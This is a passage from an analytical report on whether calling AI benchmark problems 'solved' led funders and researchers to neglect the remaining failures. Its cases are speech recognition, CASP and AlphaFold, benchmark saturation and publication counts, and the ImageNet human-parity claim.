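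Liberman credits the recovery in 1986 to Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, who made funding depend on measurement. All the teams worked on the same data, and a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), scored their systems. The usual measure in speech recognition is the word error rate, (S + D + I)/N, where N is the number of words spoken and S, D and I are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra words in the system's transcript.

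Researchers grumbled that being tested twice a year was like being back in first grade. But the scores addressed Pierce's complaint, because a sponsor could see whether a project was making progress, and a chart of falling error rates helped managers ask for more money. Teams that had objected to the tests eventually tested themselves every hour, and some groups joined the evaluations without any funding. Speech and language research then had nearly continuous government support for about three decades.

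Benchmarks therefore attracted funding to this field long before anyone could blame them for reducing it. But they also tied the case for funding to visible progress on particular tests. This works well while scores are improving, but becomes awkward when a system does well on the easier tests and still does badly on the rest.

### "Solved" in the late 1990s

By the late 1990s people could buy dictation software, and companies were using speech recognition in telephone services. Nelson Morgan, who directed the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, wrote in *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* (Speech Technology Magazine, 2002) that DARPA's spending on speech research then declined, and that people often said the problem was essentially "solved". Morgan thought exaggerated claims might have been to blame, since they encouraged people to expect the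 talking computers of *Star Trek* at any moment.

The remaining failures, all cases of distribution shift, were large and well known. In recent NIST tests, systems still had word error rates of 25 to 30% on telephone conversations, about ten times the rate on simpler tasks. They did much worse on meetings recorded by microphones a few feet away. In a car, unless the driver wore a headset, a system typically had to train on that driver's voice and could recognize only a small set of words that sounded very different from one another.

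Of the available histories, this one comes closest to showing that calling a problem solved leads to its neglect. People called the problem solved, and funding fell, even though anyone in the field could look up the failures. But Morgan gives no figures, and he doesn't quite say that the talk caused the cuts. He led an institute that did speech research, so he had an interest in seeing the funding restored. DARPA also tends to fund research in programmes of about five years, so spending can dip between programmes without the agency changing its mind about the subject. And once companies were selling speech products, officials could reasonably have expected them to pay for improvements, though Morgan says industry was also cutting its support for basic speech research.

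The decline was brief, whatever caused it. In 2002 DARPA began a programme called Effective Affordable Reusable Speech-to-text (EARS) to cut the word error rate on conversations by a factor of five within five years, from 25 to 30% down to 5 or 6%. EARS also covered several languages, punctuation and the removal of false starts, and part of its budget was for methods radically different from existing ones. DARPA planned a second programme for late 2002, Speech in Noisy Environments (SPINE), to work on spoken commands against background noise.

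DARPA ended EARS around 2005, before its planned five years were up, and moved on to GALE, a programme to transcribe and translate foreign speech and text. Systems did not reach error rates near the EARS target until 2016, when Microsoft claimed human parity on telephone conversations. SPINE is weaker evidence of renewed effort, because Morgan described it before it had started, and the announcement of a programme does not show that money was spent on it.

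The sequence looks like a short period of neglect followed by redirection. DARPA returned to the same task in a harder form that covered two of the main failures, conversation and noise, but not all of them. Morgan lists recognition that works regardless of accent among the advances that would have to wait even if the new programmes succeeded, so a speaker with an unusual accent had less to gain from the redirection than someone making an ordinary phone call.

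DARPA's budget is also an incomplete measure of the work, and a history based on it alone would exaggerate the gap. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) was funding Malach, a project on 116,000 hours of video interviews collected by a foundation for Holocaust survivors. European projects were working on meetings, where recognition was at its worst.

Government support did weaken later, for a different reason. In 2017 the annual Jelinek workshop on speech and language technology ran entirely on industry money for the first time. Companies were by then investing far more in speech than government grants typically provided, which made it harder to argue that the field needed public money. Total spending may well have risen, but companies tend to pay for work that leads to products and leave less room for speculative research. Growth in total spending on a task can therefore coincide with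 less money for fixing the failures that are less profitable to fix.

### Protein structure: a declaration by the judges

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take years. Every two years since 1994, a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested how well computers can predict the shape from the amino acid sequence alone. The organisers collect structures that laboratories have not yet made public, the teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare the two. CASP is stricter than most AI benchmarks because the answers cannot have leaked into the training data.

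The usual score, the global distance test, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one, calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), and average the four percentages. If the percentages are 80, 92, 98 and 100, the score is 92.5. When the score is above about 90, the remaining differences are no larger than one would expect from errors in the laboratory measurements.

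In 2020 AlphaFold2, a system from the London company DeepMind, scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the targets. CASP's organisers announced the result in *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). One of them, Andriy Kryshtafovych, said that the problem had been "largely solved for single proteins" and that the way was open to work on complexes, in which several proteins fit together. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, said, "In some sense, the problem is solved," a remark that Nature quoted at the start of *After AlphaFold* (2022), its report on the next round.

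MacKenzie's certainty trough implies that specialists should be more doubtful than everyone else. Here the people who knew the test best declared the problem solved, but they limited the claim. Kryshtafovych's statement covers single proteins, and a note at the end of the press release calls complexes "a next frontier". The headline has no such limit, and it was the part most people were likely to see.

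Later rounds support the limited version. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report that scores for single proteins rose slightly between 2020 and 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, although DeepMind had released AlphaFold3. They think that for most proteins the models already agree with experiment as closely as the measurements allow. This is saturation with an identifiable cause, and it supports the sufficiency prediction for most single proteins. Results on other tasks in the 2024 round, CASP16, were very different.

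| Task | Result in CASP16 (2024) |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Near the limit of measurement for most, with more failures among large proteins |
| Protein complexes | Contacts between proteins scored about 0.8 out of 1 on average, after a huge gain in 2022 |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | Poor scores on three of eight targets |
| RNA, a relative of DNA | Poor unless a related structure was already known, and deep learning did no better than older methods |
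| Molecules that change shape | Generally poor without a known structure to copy, on a small set of targets |
| Drug-like molecules bound to proteins | AlphaFold3 beat every entrant, but results often fell short of experiment |

Even among single proteins, the best model scored below 90 for 21 proteins or parts of proteins, 18 of which came from targets of at least 500 amino acids. Earlier rounds of the contest had also made the task easier than real research by telling teams how many copies of each protein a complex contained, which a biologist may not know. CASP16 withheld this information at first, and many teams could still work it out, but only for about 70% of the targets.

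### Did "solved" cost CASP its grant?

CASP ran short of money in 2025. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for much of its operation, and the award dates allow at least a rough test of whether the declaration caused the shortfall.

NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2021) records a renewal worth $638,990 for that year, after the declaration. The applicants had evidently written the project summary before AlphaFold2's results were known, since it describes the 2018 contest as the most recent and models as "still seldom competitive with experiment". The 2024 record, under the same title, has the same summary and sum. Because a multi-year grant normally continues on its original terms, these payments are little evidence of what the NIH thought of CASP after 2020, or of whether calling the problem "solved" did harm.

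In 2022, NIH gave the organisers an additional $297,890 for *Prospective analysis to determine model accuracy performance and boundaries*, a sum equal to nearly half a year's funding from the main grant. The money was to compare AlphaFold2's published models with structures that laboratories released later, and to find out where the models were inaccurate and whether the system's own estimates of its accuracy could be trusted. AlphaFold2's success brought in money for studying its remaining failures because so many biologists had begun to use the models.

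The project period ended on 31 May 2025. On 19 July the organisers announced in CASP's *Message Board* (2025) that the contest had "run into funding difficulties" and that Google DeepMind had made a one-time, unrestricted gift to keep it going until they found longer-term support.

The rival explanation is turmoil at the NIH, which in 2025 cancelled many grants and delayed decisions on others across medicine and biology, including in fields that nobody had called solved. *AI for scientific discovery is a social problem* takes roughly this view, treating the lapse as an example of how fragile scientific infrastructure becomes when government support wavers.

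The disruption can't fully explain the shortage, which began earlier. In September 2024, while the old grant was still running, the organisers said an "extremely tight funding situation" would probably end the travel awards they gave to successful teams. The earlier shortage isn't clearly a result of the declaration either. The grant was the same in dollars in 2024 as in 2021, but US prices had risen by roughly 15%, and the contest had added RNA, drug-like molecules and molecules that change shape.

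The evidence for blaming the word "solved" is weak. The only decision the NIH clearly made in response to AlphaFold2 was to give CASP more money, and the lapse coincided with trouble at the agency unrelated to protein structure. Still, an expiring grant has to compete for renewal, and a reviewer could easily have asked why the public should keep paying to test a solved problem. The reviewers' comments would settle the question. If they praised the application and the NIH still didn't fund it, the wider disruption would be the better explanation.

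DeepMind's gift raised a separate concern because the company was now funding a contest that tests its own products. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold2, sits on CASP's scientific advisory board. CASP uses independent assessors and unpublished structures, which limits what a donor could influence, but a benchmark that depends on money from the companies it ranks is in a weaker position than one with public funding.

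### How the contest changed

CASP continued, turning to problems AI could not yet solve. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* says the partial solution of 2020 "freed CASP to shift its focus" to harder problems such as complexes and RNA. In April 2025 CASP's organisers and some colleagues announced a workshop on whether the field's benchmarks still measured progress and whether that progress served needs such as drug discovery.

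The main goal of the seventeenth round, in 2026, was to encourage breakthroughs in areas where deep learning had not yet produced them, including antibody complexes, RNA, drug-like molecules and molecules that change shape (CASP, 2026). The round still included difficult single proteins, such as very large ones and those with few known relatives. In its request to laboratories for new structures, CASP said that, as a rule of thumb, it wanted those AlphaFold3 struggled with, and that a structure was probably too easy if AlphaFold3 could produce a good model of it.

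This kind of redirection protects against neglect, because the organisers choose the test cases from the failures that remain. But scores from 2026 will be hard to compare with earlier ones, since the targets are harder by design, and a biologist studying an ordinary protein will learn less from them about how well the software is likely to work.

Claims that a problem is solved also seem to have provoked further testing. The same request mentions claims that deep learning has solved the structures of RNA and DNA, but reports that in CASP16 and a later public competition the new methods were usually no better than the older ones. CASP then included a varied set of these molecules in its 2026 round to test newer methods. The organisers had wanted to work on RNA since 2022, so the claims didn't create their interest, but they gave the re-test a more specific purpose.

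The round went ahead despite the funding trouble. Teams finished their predictions by September 2026, and the results conference took place in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including one for antibody and other immune complexes. These rankings are relative, so a team could come first with inaccurate models if every entrant in its category did badly. The footer of CASP's website still lists an NIH institute as its sponsor, but this is weak evidence of a new grant.

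### The end of the AlphaFold team

In August 2026 Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* confirmed a Financial Times report that DeepMind had dissolved the group. Jumper had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic, a rival AI company. Others had moved to different projects at Google, DeepMind's parent company, or to Isomorphic Labs, a related drug developer. A spokesperson said that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. AlphaFold's database and prediction server stayed online.

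Experts outside the company explained the decision by saying the work was finished. Moult said DeepMind had chosen protein structure because it offered a clean way to show whether they had succeeded, and that once they had, they would naturally look for the next mission. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group helped lay the groundwork for AlphaFold, asked, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" This is the clearest case in any of these histories of people giving "solved" as a reason to stop. But neither Moult nor Marks made the decision, and there was also a commercial motive. Making AlphaFold free had reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue.

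DeepMind kept the team together for several years after its system reached the target in 2020, and in 2024 it released AlphaFold3, which also handles DNA, RNA and possible drugs. By the time the group broke up, DeepMind had made the program and its trained weights available for academic research, and independent teams had built their own versions. Moult told Scientific American that "a whole string of these problems" was not fully solved, including how proteins change shape, but he doubted that the break-up would do serious harm because others were already working on them.

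That openness makes protein structure an unusually favourable case. When a company abandons a product that only its own engineers can study or modify, outsiders may still find the failures but can't take over the repairs. Drug companies' interest in several of the failures also helped. In CASP16, Hoffmann-La Roche and Idorsia Pharmaceuticals supplied four datasets on how drug-like molecules bind to proteins.

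### Money for robustness itself

The neglect prediction would be much weaker if funders had responded to declarations with large programmes on the remaining failures. In image recognition and machine learning more generally, they did set up some programmes, though not quickly. Researchers described adversarial examples for modern neural networks in 2013, and claims of better-than-human accuracy on ImageNet followed in 2015. DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme on defences against adversarial attacks, in 2019. In 2020 Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology began leading one of its teams, in what Intel described as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort.

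The NSF followed in 2023 with Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme for research on AI that stays safe in conditions its designers didn't foresee. The NSF planned to spend about $20 million on it over two years, with part of the money coming from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. That is about $10 million a year, roughly sixteen times what the NIH was paying to run CASP, but it had to cover every kind of system that learns from data, from robots to medical software.

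These programmes show that funders still paid for robustness work after the scores looked good, which rules out the simplest version of the neglect argument. They don't show that funders paid as much, or as early, as they would have without the declarations. Four years passed between the ImageNet claims and GARD, but a new public programme often takes years to organise, and research on adversarial examples might have received the same funding on the same schedule if nobody had mentioned human performance.

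The total funding is hard to add up because much of the relevant work is described in other terms. EARS paid for research on conversational speech, and the NIH's extra $297,890 paid for a map of where AlphaFold2 goes wrong. Both dealt with robustness, but anyone searching grant titles for that word would miss them.

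## Publication counts and surveys: where researchers' attention went

Researchers choose topics for reasons other than money. If they neglect a task's remaining failures, the papers they publish and the benchmarks they report should show it. Papers are easier to count than grants because most are public and dated. But even deciding when a benchmark has no room left for improvement is harder than it looks.

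### Measuring saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Mubashara Akhtar of ETH Zurich, Anka Reuel of Stanford University and their colleagues measure a benchmark's saturation with an index between 0 and 1. A higher value means the best models are harder to tell apart.

The calculation starts with the gap between the best model's score, s₁, and the fifth-best model's score, s₅. Some of that gap may be luck, since a different set of questions would have given slightly different scores. For a test with n questions, the typical size of a chance gap, called its standard error, is roughly

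SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n].

R is the gap divided by its standard error, (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and the index is exp(−R²). The index equals 1 when the first and fifth models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. The researchers label an index of 0.7 or more "high" and one of 0.9 or more "very high".

By default, they use the square root of the number of questions in the formula instead of the number itself, because their tests range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest tests would otherwise almost always get a low index.

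Suppose the best model scores 0.95 on a test of 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 0.93. The gap is 0.02, and the formula's numerator is 0.0475 + 0.0651 = 0.1126.

| Test size used in the formula | Standard error | R | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the real size) | 0.011 | 1.88 | 0.03 | Low |
| 31.6 (the square root, the default) | 0.060 | 0.34 | 0.89 | High |
| 1 (size ignored) | 0.336 | 0.06 | 0.996 | Very high |

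The models and their answers are the same in every row, so whether this benchmark counts as saturated depends on a modelling choice. Akhtar and colleagues found that switching from the square root to the real size hardly changes the order of the benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) keep the same label on a five-label scale.

The labels are also hard to reconcile with the researchers' own test for whether two models differ, which requires R to exceed 1.96 at the usual 95% level. In the example, R is 1.88 at the real test size, so the gap could still be luck even though the index is close to zero. But the formula treats the two models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. If the fifth model missed the same 50 questions as the best model and 20 more, the best model was right in all 20 cases where only one of them was, and luck would be a very poor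 explanation for the gap. Overall scores can't show whether this happened, so someone would have to compare the models' answers question by question.

All 60 benchmarks test language models on text. With the default setting, 29 had a high or very high index, including 14 that were very high. Using the real test sizes could only lower the total.

These 29 also can't be counted as solved tasks, because the formula contains no independent estimate of the highest possible score. Five models all stuck at 40% would also get a high index. Akhtar and colleagues call that situation stagnation and warn against reading it as success. They do say that if a benchmark was valid, saturation means the task "can be considered 'solved'". Most of the difficulty is in establishing validity, since a test without scrawled digits can't show that a machine reads them.

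Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a joint analysis of the benchmarks' properties. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. Part of the test-size effect comes from how the index is defined, since adding questions raises R for any given gap. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than those written by paid crowdworkers. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

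### What developers and researchers do when scores are high

In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their own models on 52 benchmarks. By August 2025, at least one company's models had reached 80% on 27 of them. Fifteen of the other 25 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. Companies tended to report a benchmark less often, or drop it, once their models did well on it.

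After 2023 the three companies adopted no new benchmarks for reading comprehension or commonsense reasoning, although other researchers had published several. The companies seem to have treated these problems as solved, and to have done so early, since a model that scores 80% still gets one question in five wrong. When a company stops reporting results on a test at that point, outsiders can no longer easily see whether the remaining errors go away. The company may still run the test privately, and its engineers may still work on the errors.

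Most benchmarks never feature in a company's announcement. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) studied 3,765 computer vision and language benchmarks using Papers With Code, a public website that collected benchmark results. For each year, they classed a benchmark as new, producing record scores, established but without a new record, or disbanded, meaning no further results appeared. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates, and many language benchmarks stopped producing record scores from 2019 onwards.

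Tasks show a different pattern from benchmarks. Researchers never entirely stopped setting records on any established language task. They were still setting records in image classification well into 2021, six years after the first claims of better-than-human accuracy on ImageNet, and they kept adding benchmarks that tested whether a system could learn from a few examples. Researchers evidently stopped using particular tests but kept working on the task, which fits the redirection prediction better than the neglect prediction.

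Ott and colleagues also explain that record scores may stop rising on a chart because the technology is stuck, researchers have lost interest, or the score has reached its limit. The chart looks much the same in all three cases, but only a loss of interest could be neglect. A flat line may also be temporary. When they sorted 1,079 score histories by shape, 460 rose fairly steadily and 378 levelled off early, but 241 stayed flat for a long time and then jumped.

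Their data have large gaps. To estimate how large, they read 365 papers that cited a random selection of benchmarks and found 14 with record scores the website had missed. This suggested that the website held about a third of all records, though 14 papers is a small base for that estimate. More importantly, data on record scores leave out much of the work this report covers, such as a paper showing that an ImageNet classifier fails on tilted photographs, because such papers don't set records.

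An earlier study by the same group compared what doctors and other clinicians wanted from AI with the benchmarks available. Clinicians most urgently wanted help with documentation and administrative work, which had no benchmark. This resembles what Frickel and colleagues call undone science, but a declaration of success can't have caused the gap, because nobody had declared these problems solved.

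### Crowding onto a few datasets

Researchers who leave a saturated benchmark may crowd onto another popular one and miss the same failures again. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) tested for this crowding using Papers With Code's records for 2015 to 2020, covering 26,691 papers on 133 tasks.

Koch and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If a task has n datasets, xᵢ is the number of times papers use dataset i, and x̄ is the average, the coefficient is Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄). They multiplied this by n/(n − 1) to correct for small numbers of datasets. The result is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. For example, if they use one dataset 70 times and three others 10 times each, the uncorrected coefficient is 0.45 and the corrected one is 0.60.

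That was also the median for all the tasks in 2020. Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, after adjusting for the size and age of each task. The trend was weaker in language research, where its direction depended on the statistical model. Across the whole field, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

Researchers also relied heavily on datasets made for other tasks. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation used a dataset made for that purpose. Borrowing datasets saves money, and sharing them lets researchers compare results, so neither practice is bad in itself. But when most of a community uses the same few datasets, nearly everyone can miss a failure that never shows up in them.

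Failures could plausibly go unnoticed this way, but that doesn't show that declaring a problem solved causes neglect. Concentration rose across computer vision and general machine learning methods, not just in tasks that people had called solved. Koch and colleagues point to more ordinary causes, such as the cost of building large datasets and the prestige of a record on a famous one. Their figures count a paper that adds a tenth of a point to an ImageNet score the same as one that shows how to fool the classifier, since both use ImageNet. The records are also uneven, because volunteers supplied many and a keyword search found others.

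### Crowding onto one method

Bernard Koch, who led the dataset study, later studied machine learning techniques as well. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) draws on interviews with researchers, officials and executives, and on estimates of how often papers on different techniques appeared from 1993 to 2018. Papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, increased sharply in 2013. Papers on rival techniques, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks, stayed at about the same level.

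Koch and Peterson treat that flat output as a decline because the field was growing so fast. If a technique accounts for 500 of 5,000 papers one year and 500 of 20,000 some years later, its share has fallen from 10% to 2.5%, even if no one has stopped working on it.

They blame benchmarks for part of the narrowing. When a researcher needs a record score to publish in a good venue, the safest plan is to make a small change to the current best system. An anonymous scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power was "the path of least resistance" because some improvement was guaranteed, whereas a real breakthrough was unpredictable. Older papers often included a learning curve, a chart of accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method could get credit for learning from little data. Tables that show only accuracy have largely replaced these charts.

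Deep learning's rivals arguably lost fairly. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and the rivals couldn't make the same use of larger datasets and faster chips. When two researchers complained in 2017 that deep learning had become "alchemy", Yann LeCun replied that rejecting methods that work better just because they have no theory yet is like looking for lost car keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else. Koch and Peterson themselves credit the narrow focus with much of AI's progress, and say nobody can answer whether it produces knowledge better or worse than open-ended research does.

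Researchers turned to deep learning about two years before anyone claimed superhuman accuracy on ImageNet. They switched because it had started to outperform other methods, while the task was still unsolved. Someone who began counting papers in 2015 and found little work on the alternatives could easily blame the declaration for a change that was already under way. Koch and Peterson's argument has since become common in discussions of benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review, repeats the argument but cites them for it, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

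### Counting papers on the failures themselves

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published in June 2016, is a useful marker for work on distribution shift. It lists five research problems whose solutions would help prevent AI accidents, including robustness to "distributional change". For example, a cleaning robot trained in an office might be dangerous in a factory. A speech recognizer trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, and may assign high confidence to its wrong transcriptions.

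Researchers had studied this problem for years under names such as dataset shift. Now people worried about accidents from increasingly capable AI took it up too, becoming a new "relevant social group" in Pinch and Bijker's terms. The paper came out a year after the ImageNet claims, and Amodei and his colleagues began by citing AI's rapid progress as a reason to think about its effects. Progress therefore drew attention to a problem that remained unsolved, but they weren't answering anyone who had called image recognition solved, so this is only weak support for the provocation prediction.

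Since 2019, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini has kept a running list of papers on adversarial examples posted to arXiv, a free online archive. It contains thousands of papers, nearly all from after the ImageNet claims of 2015, so researchers didn't simply lose interest in how machines fail after hearing that they see better than people. But the list doesn't show that the claims caused the growth in papers. Adversarial examples were still a recent discovery in 2015, so interest would probably have risen anyway. More researchers were also posting their work on arXiv, which makes the growth look larger than it was.

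The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, published a broader count in 2024. It found about 30,000 papers related to AI safety from 2017 to 2022. Yearly output roughly quadrupled, but these papers made up only about 2% of AI research. An update for 2018 to 2023 also put the share at about 2%, though the two periods overlap by five years, so the figures were unlikely to differ much.

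These figures show that safety research is growing fast but is still very small. Whether its share of AI research rose depends on how fast the whole field grew. If AI research doubled while safety papers quadrupled, the share doubled, perhaps from 1.2% to 2.4%, but if AI research also quadrupled, the share stayed the same. A rounded average of 2% is consistent with either case.

The number of robustness papers and their share of all AI papers are both imperfect measures of neglect. If a thousand people enter AI to work on generating images, the share of papers on robustness falls even though every robustness researcher is still at work. If the number of robustness papers doubles while the number of hospitals that use image classifiers rises tenfold, there is much less research for each place where a failure could hurt someone. The Georgetown count's category is also too broad for comparing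 a task that people called solved with a similar one that they didn't. For example, a paper on stopping chatbots from giving dangerous advice adds to the total for AI safety but doesn't help anyone whose handwriting a machine misreads.

Distribution shift is the hardest of these topics to count because it goes by so many names. Papers With Code, for example, listed "domain adaptation", which means making a system trained on one kind of data work on another, as a separate task. A rise in the number of papers on "distribution shift" may partly reflect a change in vocabulary. The evidence that researchers did not neglect the topic is therefore weaker for distribution shift than for adversarial examples, even though ordinary users are more likely to encounter failures from distribution shift.

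More papers also don't necessarily mean more progress. If one team publishes a defence against adversarial examples and another publishes an attack that breaks it, the count rises by two but the classifier is no more robust. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in the position paper *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, argues that robustness checks often record an effect without testing any explanation for it, so later researchers have little to build on. This is an opinion, and the paper gives no figures for it. A better general training method might also make a classifier more robust without adding to the count of robustness papers.

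### What researchers think their colleagues think

A researcher's choice of topic also depends on what others in the field seem to believe. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. In May and June of that year, they asked researchers whether they agreed with each of about thirty statements, then asked them to guess what percentage of their colleagues would agree.

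Researchers misjudged their colleagues' views most on the question of scale. On average, they guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree that existing techniques, given as much data and computing power as could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP, but only 17% agreed.

| View | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
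| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| Researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |

The survey's design may explain part of this. People guessed by choosing one of five ranges, such as 0–20%, and anyone with no idea would tend to choose near the middle. That pulls the average guess towards 50%, and all four guesses in the table are closer to 50% than the true figures are. But uncertainty can't explain the guesses about linguistic structure. Half of the researchers thought that explicit representations of grammar or meaning would be necessary for some important problems, and the average guess was at least 12 points lower. These guesses moved away from 50% and again overestimated researchers' faith in scale.

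The sample is a bigger worry, because the 327 people whose results Michael and colleagues report were about 5% of the researchers they wanted to reach. Americans made up 58% of the sample, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. Many had heard of the survey on Twitter, and nearly three quarters worked in universities. If people who believed in scale were less likely to answer, the guesses may have been closer to the whole field's actual views than they appear. Confidence did not indicate accuracy, since people who felt completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error.

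The survey took place about six months before ChatGPT's release, and language models have improved enormously since then. The answers show what researchers believed in 2022 but can't establish who was right about scale. In a 2025 survey for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. That goal is more ambitious than the one in the 2022 survey, and the panel's headline result doesn't cover what respondents thought their colleagues believed.

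The 2022 result suggests that a problem might close even though most members of a group privately see it as open, because they think everyone else has moved on. Pinch and Bijker didn't consider this possibility. Michael and colleagues describe how it could happen when a young researcher avoids a topic she thinks is important because she expects reviewers to reject the paper. Suppose she wants to study why translation programs mishandle rare grammatical constructions, but expects to hear that a bigger model will fix it. Her reviewers might have agreed with her, but she never writes the paper, so neither she nor they find out. This kind of closure should be easier to reverse than closure based on real agreement, because publishing a survey could be enough to start undoing it.

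This is only a possibility so far. Michael and colleagues didn't ask whether any particular task was solved or follow what people went on to study. They also suggest that the gap between belief and practice, at least for work with neighbouring sciences, may instead exist because many researchers like the idea but don't know how to get results from it.

Misjudging colleagues also can't explain researchers' attachment to benchmarks. Researchers already expected most of their colleagues to think the field focused too much on benchmarks (the average guess was 65%), but they kept chasing scores. Koch and Peterson's explanation fits better, because a researcher who needs a record score to get published will keep pursuing one whatever her colleagues privately think of benchmarks.

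## Re-tests with new photographs: image recognition after ImageNet

Researchers kept competing for records on ImageNet for years after a computer beat the human score. From 2018, other researchers retested the leading systems on altered or newly collected photographs. Their results show which failures remained after the problem was declared solved and how long it took anyone to measure them.

### The 2015 declaration

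Microsoft researchers made the declaration in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). They reported an error rate of 4.94% on ImageNet's 100,000 test photographs and wrote that, to their knowledge, this was the first result to beat the human error rate of 5.1%. Under the contest's rules, a system makes five guesses about each photograph and fails only if all five are wrong. The rule is sensible, because a photograph labelled "horse cart" may also show a minibus, but it hides how often a system's first guess is wrong. On a separate set of 50,000 photographs, the team's best single network failed under this rule 5.71% of the time, but its first guess was wrong 21.59% of the time. The team had to combine six networks to reach 4.94%.

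The human figure comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, who ran the contest. It is based on one person, Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who wrote an interface that listed all 1,000 categories with 13 example pictures each. He mislabelled 5.1% of 1,500 photographs, or about 76, and at Microsoft's rate a system would mislabel about 74. The standard error of the human figure is √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500), or 0.57 percentage points. This is larger than the 0.16-point gap between person and machine, so the data couldn't show which was better, even on ImageNet.

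The second person, who got 12% wrong, had practised on only 100 photographs. Nearly half of that person's mistakes came from never considering the right category, which has more to do with remembering a list of 1,000 names than with eyesight. The two people labelled 204 of the same photographs, and both were wrong on only five (about 2.4%). Counting a photograph as correct when either person got it right is generous, since somebody would have to know which of them to believe. But Microsoft's figure pooled six networks, while the human figure it was compared with came from one person.

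Russakovsky and colleagues also listed the weaknesses of GoogLeNet, Google's winning system from 2014. Small or thin objects accounted for about 21% of its errors, photographs with colour filters for 13%, and sketches, toys, statues and other abstract versions of an object for about 6%. Unusual viewpoints caused some of the rest. People rarely failed for these reasons and more often confused breeds of dog. This list appeared five months before Microsoft's paper, so there was already published evidence against taking the declaration to mean that machines could now see.

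Kaiming He and colleagues also cautioned that their result did not mean machines recognised objects better than people in general, and reported that their system missed 49% of letter openers. Eckel repeated the caveat on Microsoft's blog in *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*. Jian Sun, a member of the team, said there that computers were better than people at telling breeds of sheep apart but still not perfect at telling a sheep from a cow. Sun wanted more training data and "more real-world test scenarios" to make the system robust.

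Some journalists were less careful. Johnson (2015), in *Microsoft, Google Beat Humans at Image Recognition*, told readers of EE Times to "check that one off the list, too". When the Chinese company Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58% a few months later, the Guardian compared this with about 5% for "the typical human", according to an archived copy of *Computers now better than humans at recognising and sorting images* on News Sniffer. The human figure came from one trained volunteer. VentureBeat's *Microsoft researchers say their newest deep learning system beats humans and Google* qualified the claim with the words "by one metric". These few articles are a small sample, but the contrast between the people who built the systems and those who reported on them fits MacKenzie's certainty trough.

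### How the contest ended

The declaration didn't discourage competitors. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the number of entries in each year's contest.

| Year | Entries, all tasks | Winning error in classification |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 123 | 7% |
| 2015 | 157 | 3.6% |
| 2016 | 172 | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 115 | 2.3% |

Part of the rise may come from a task added to the contest in 2015, finding objects in video. The fall in 2017 may reflect the shorter gap of about nine months since the previous round.

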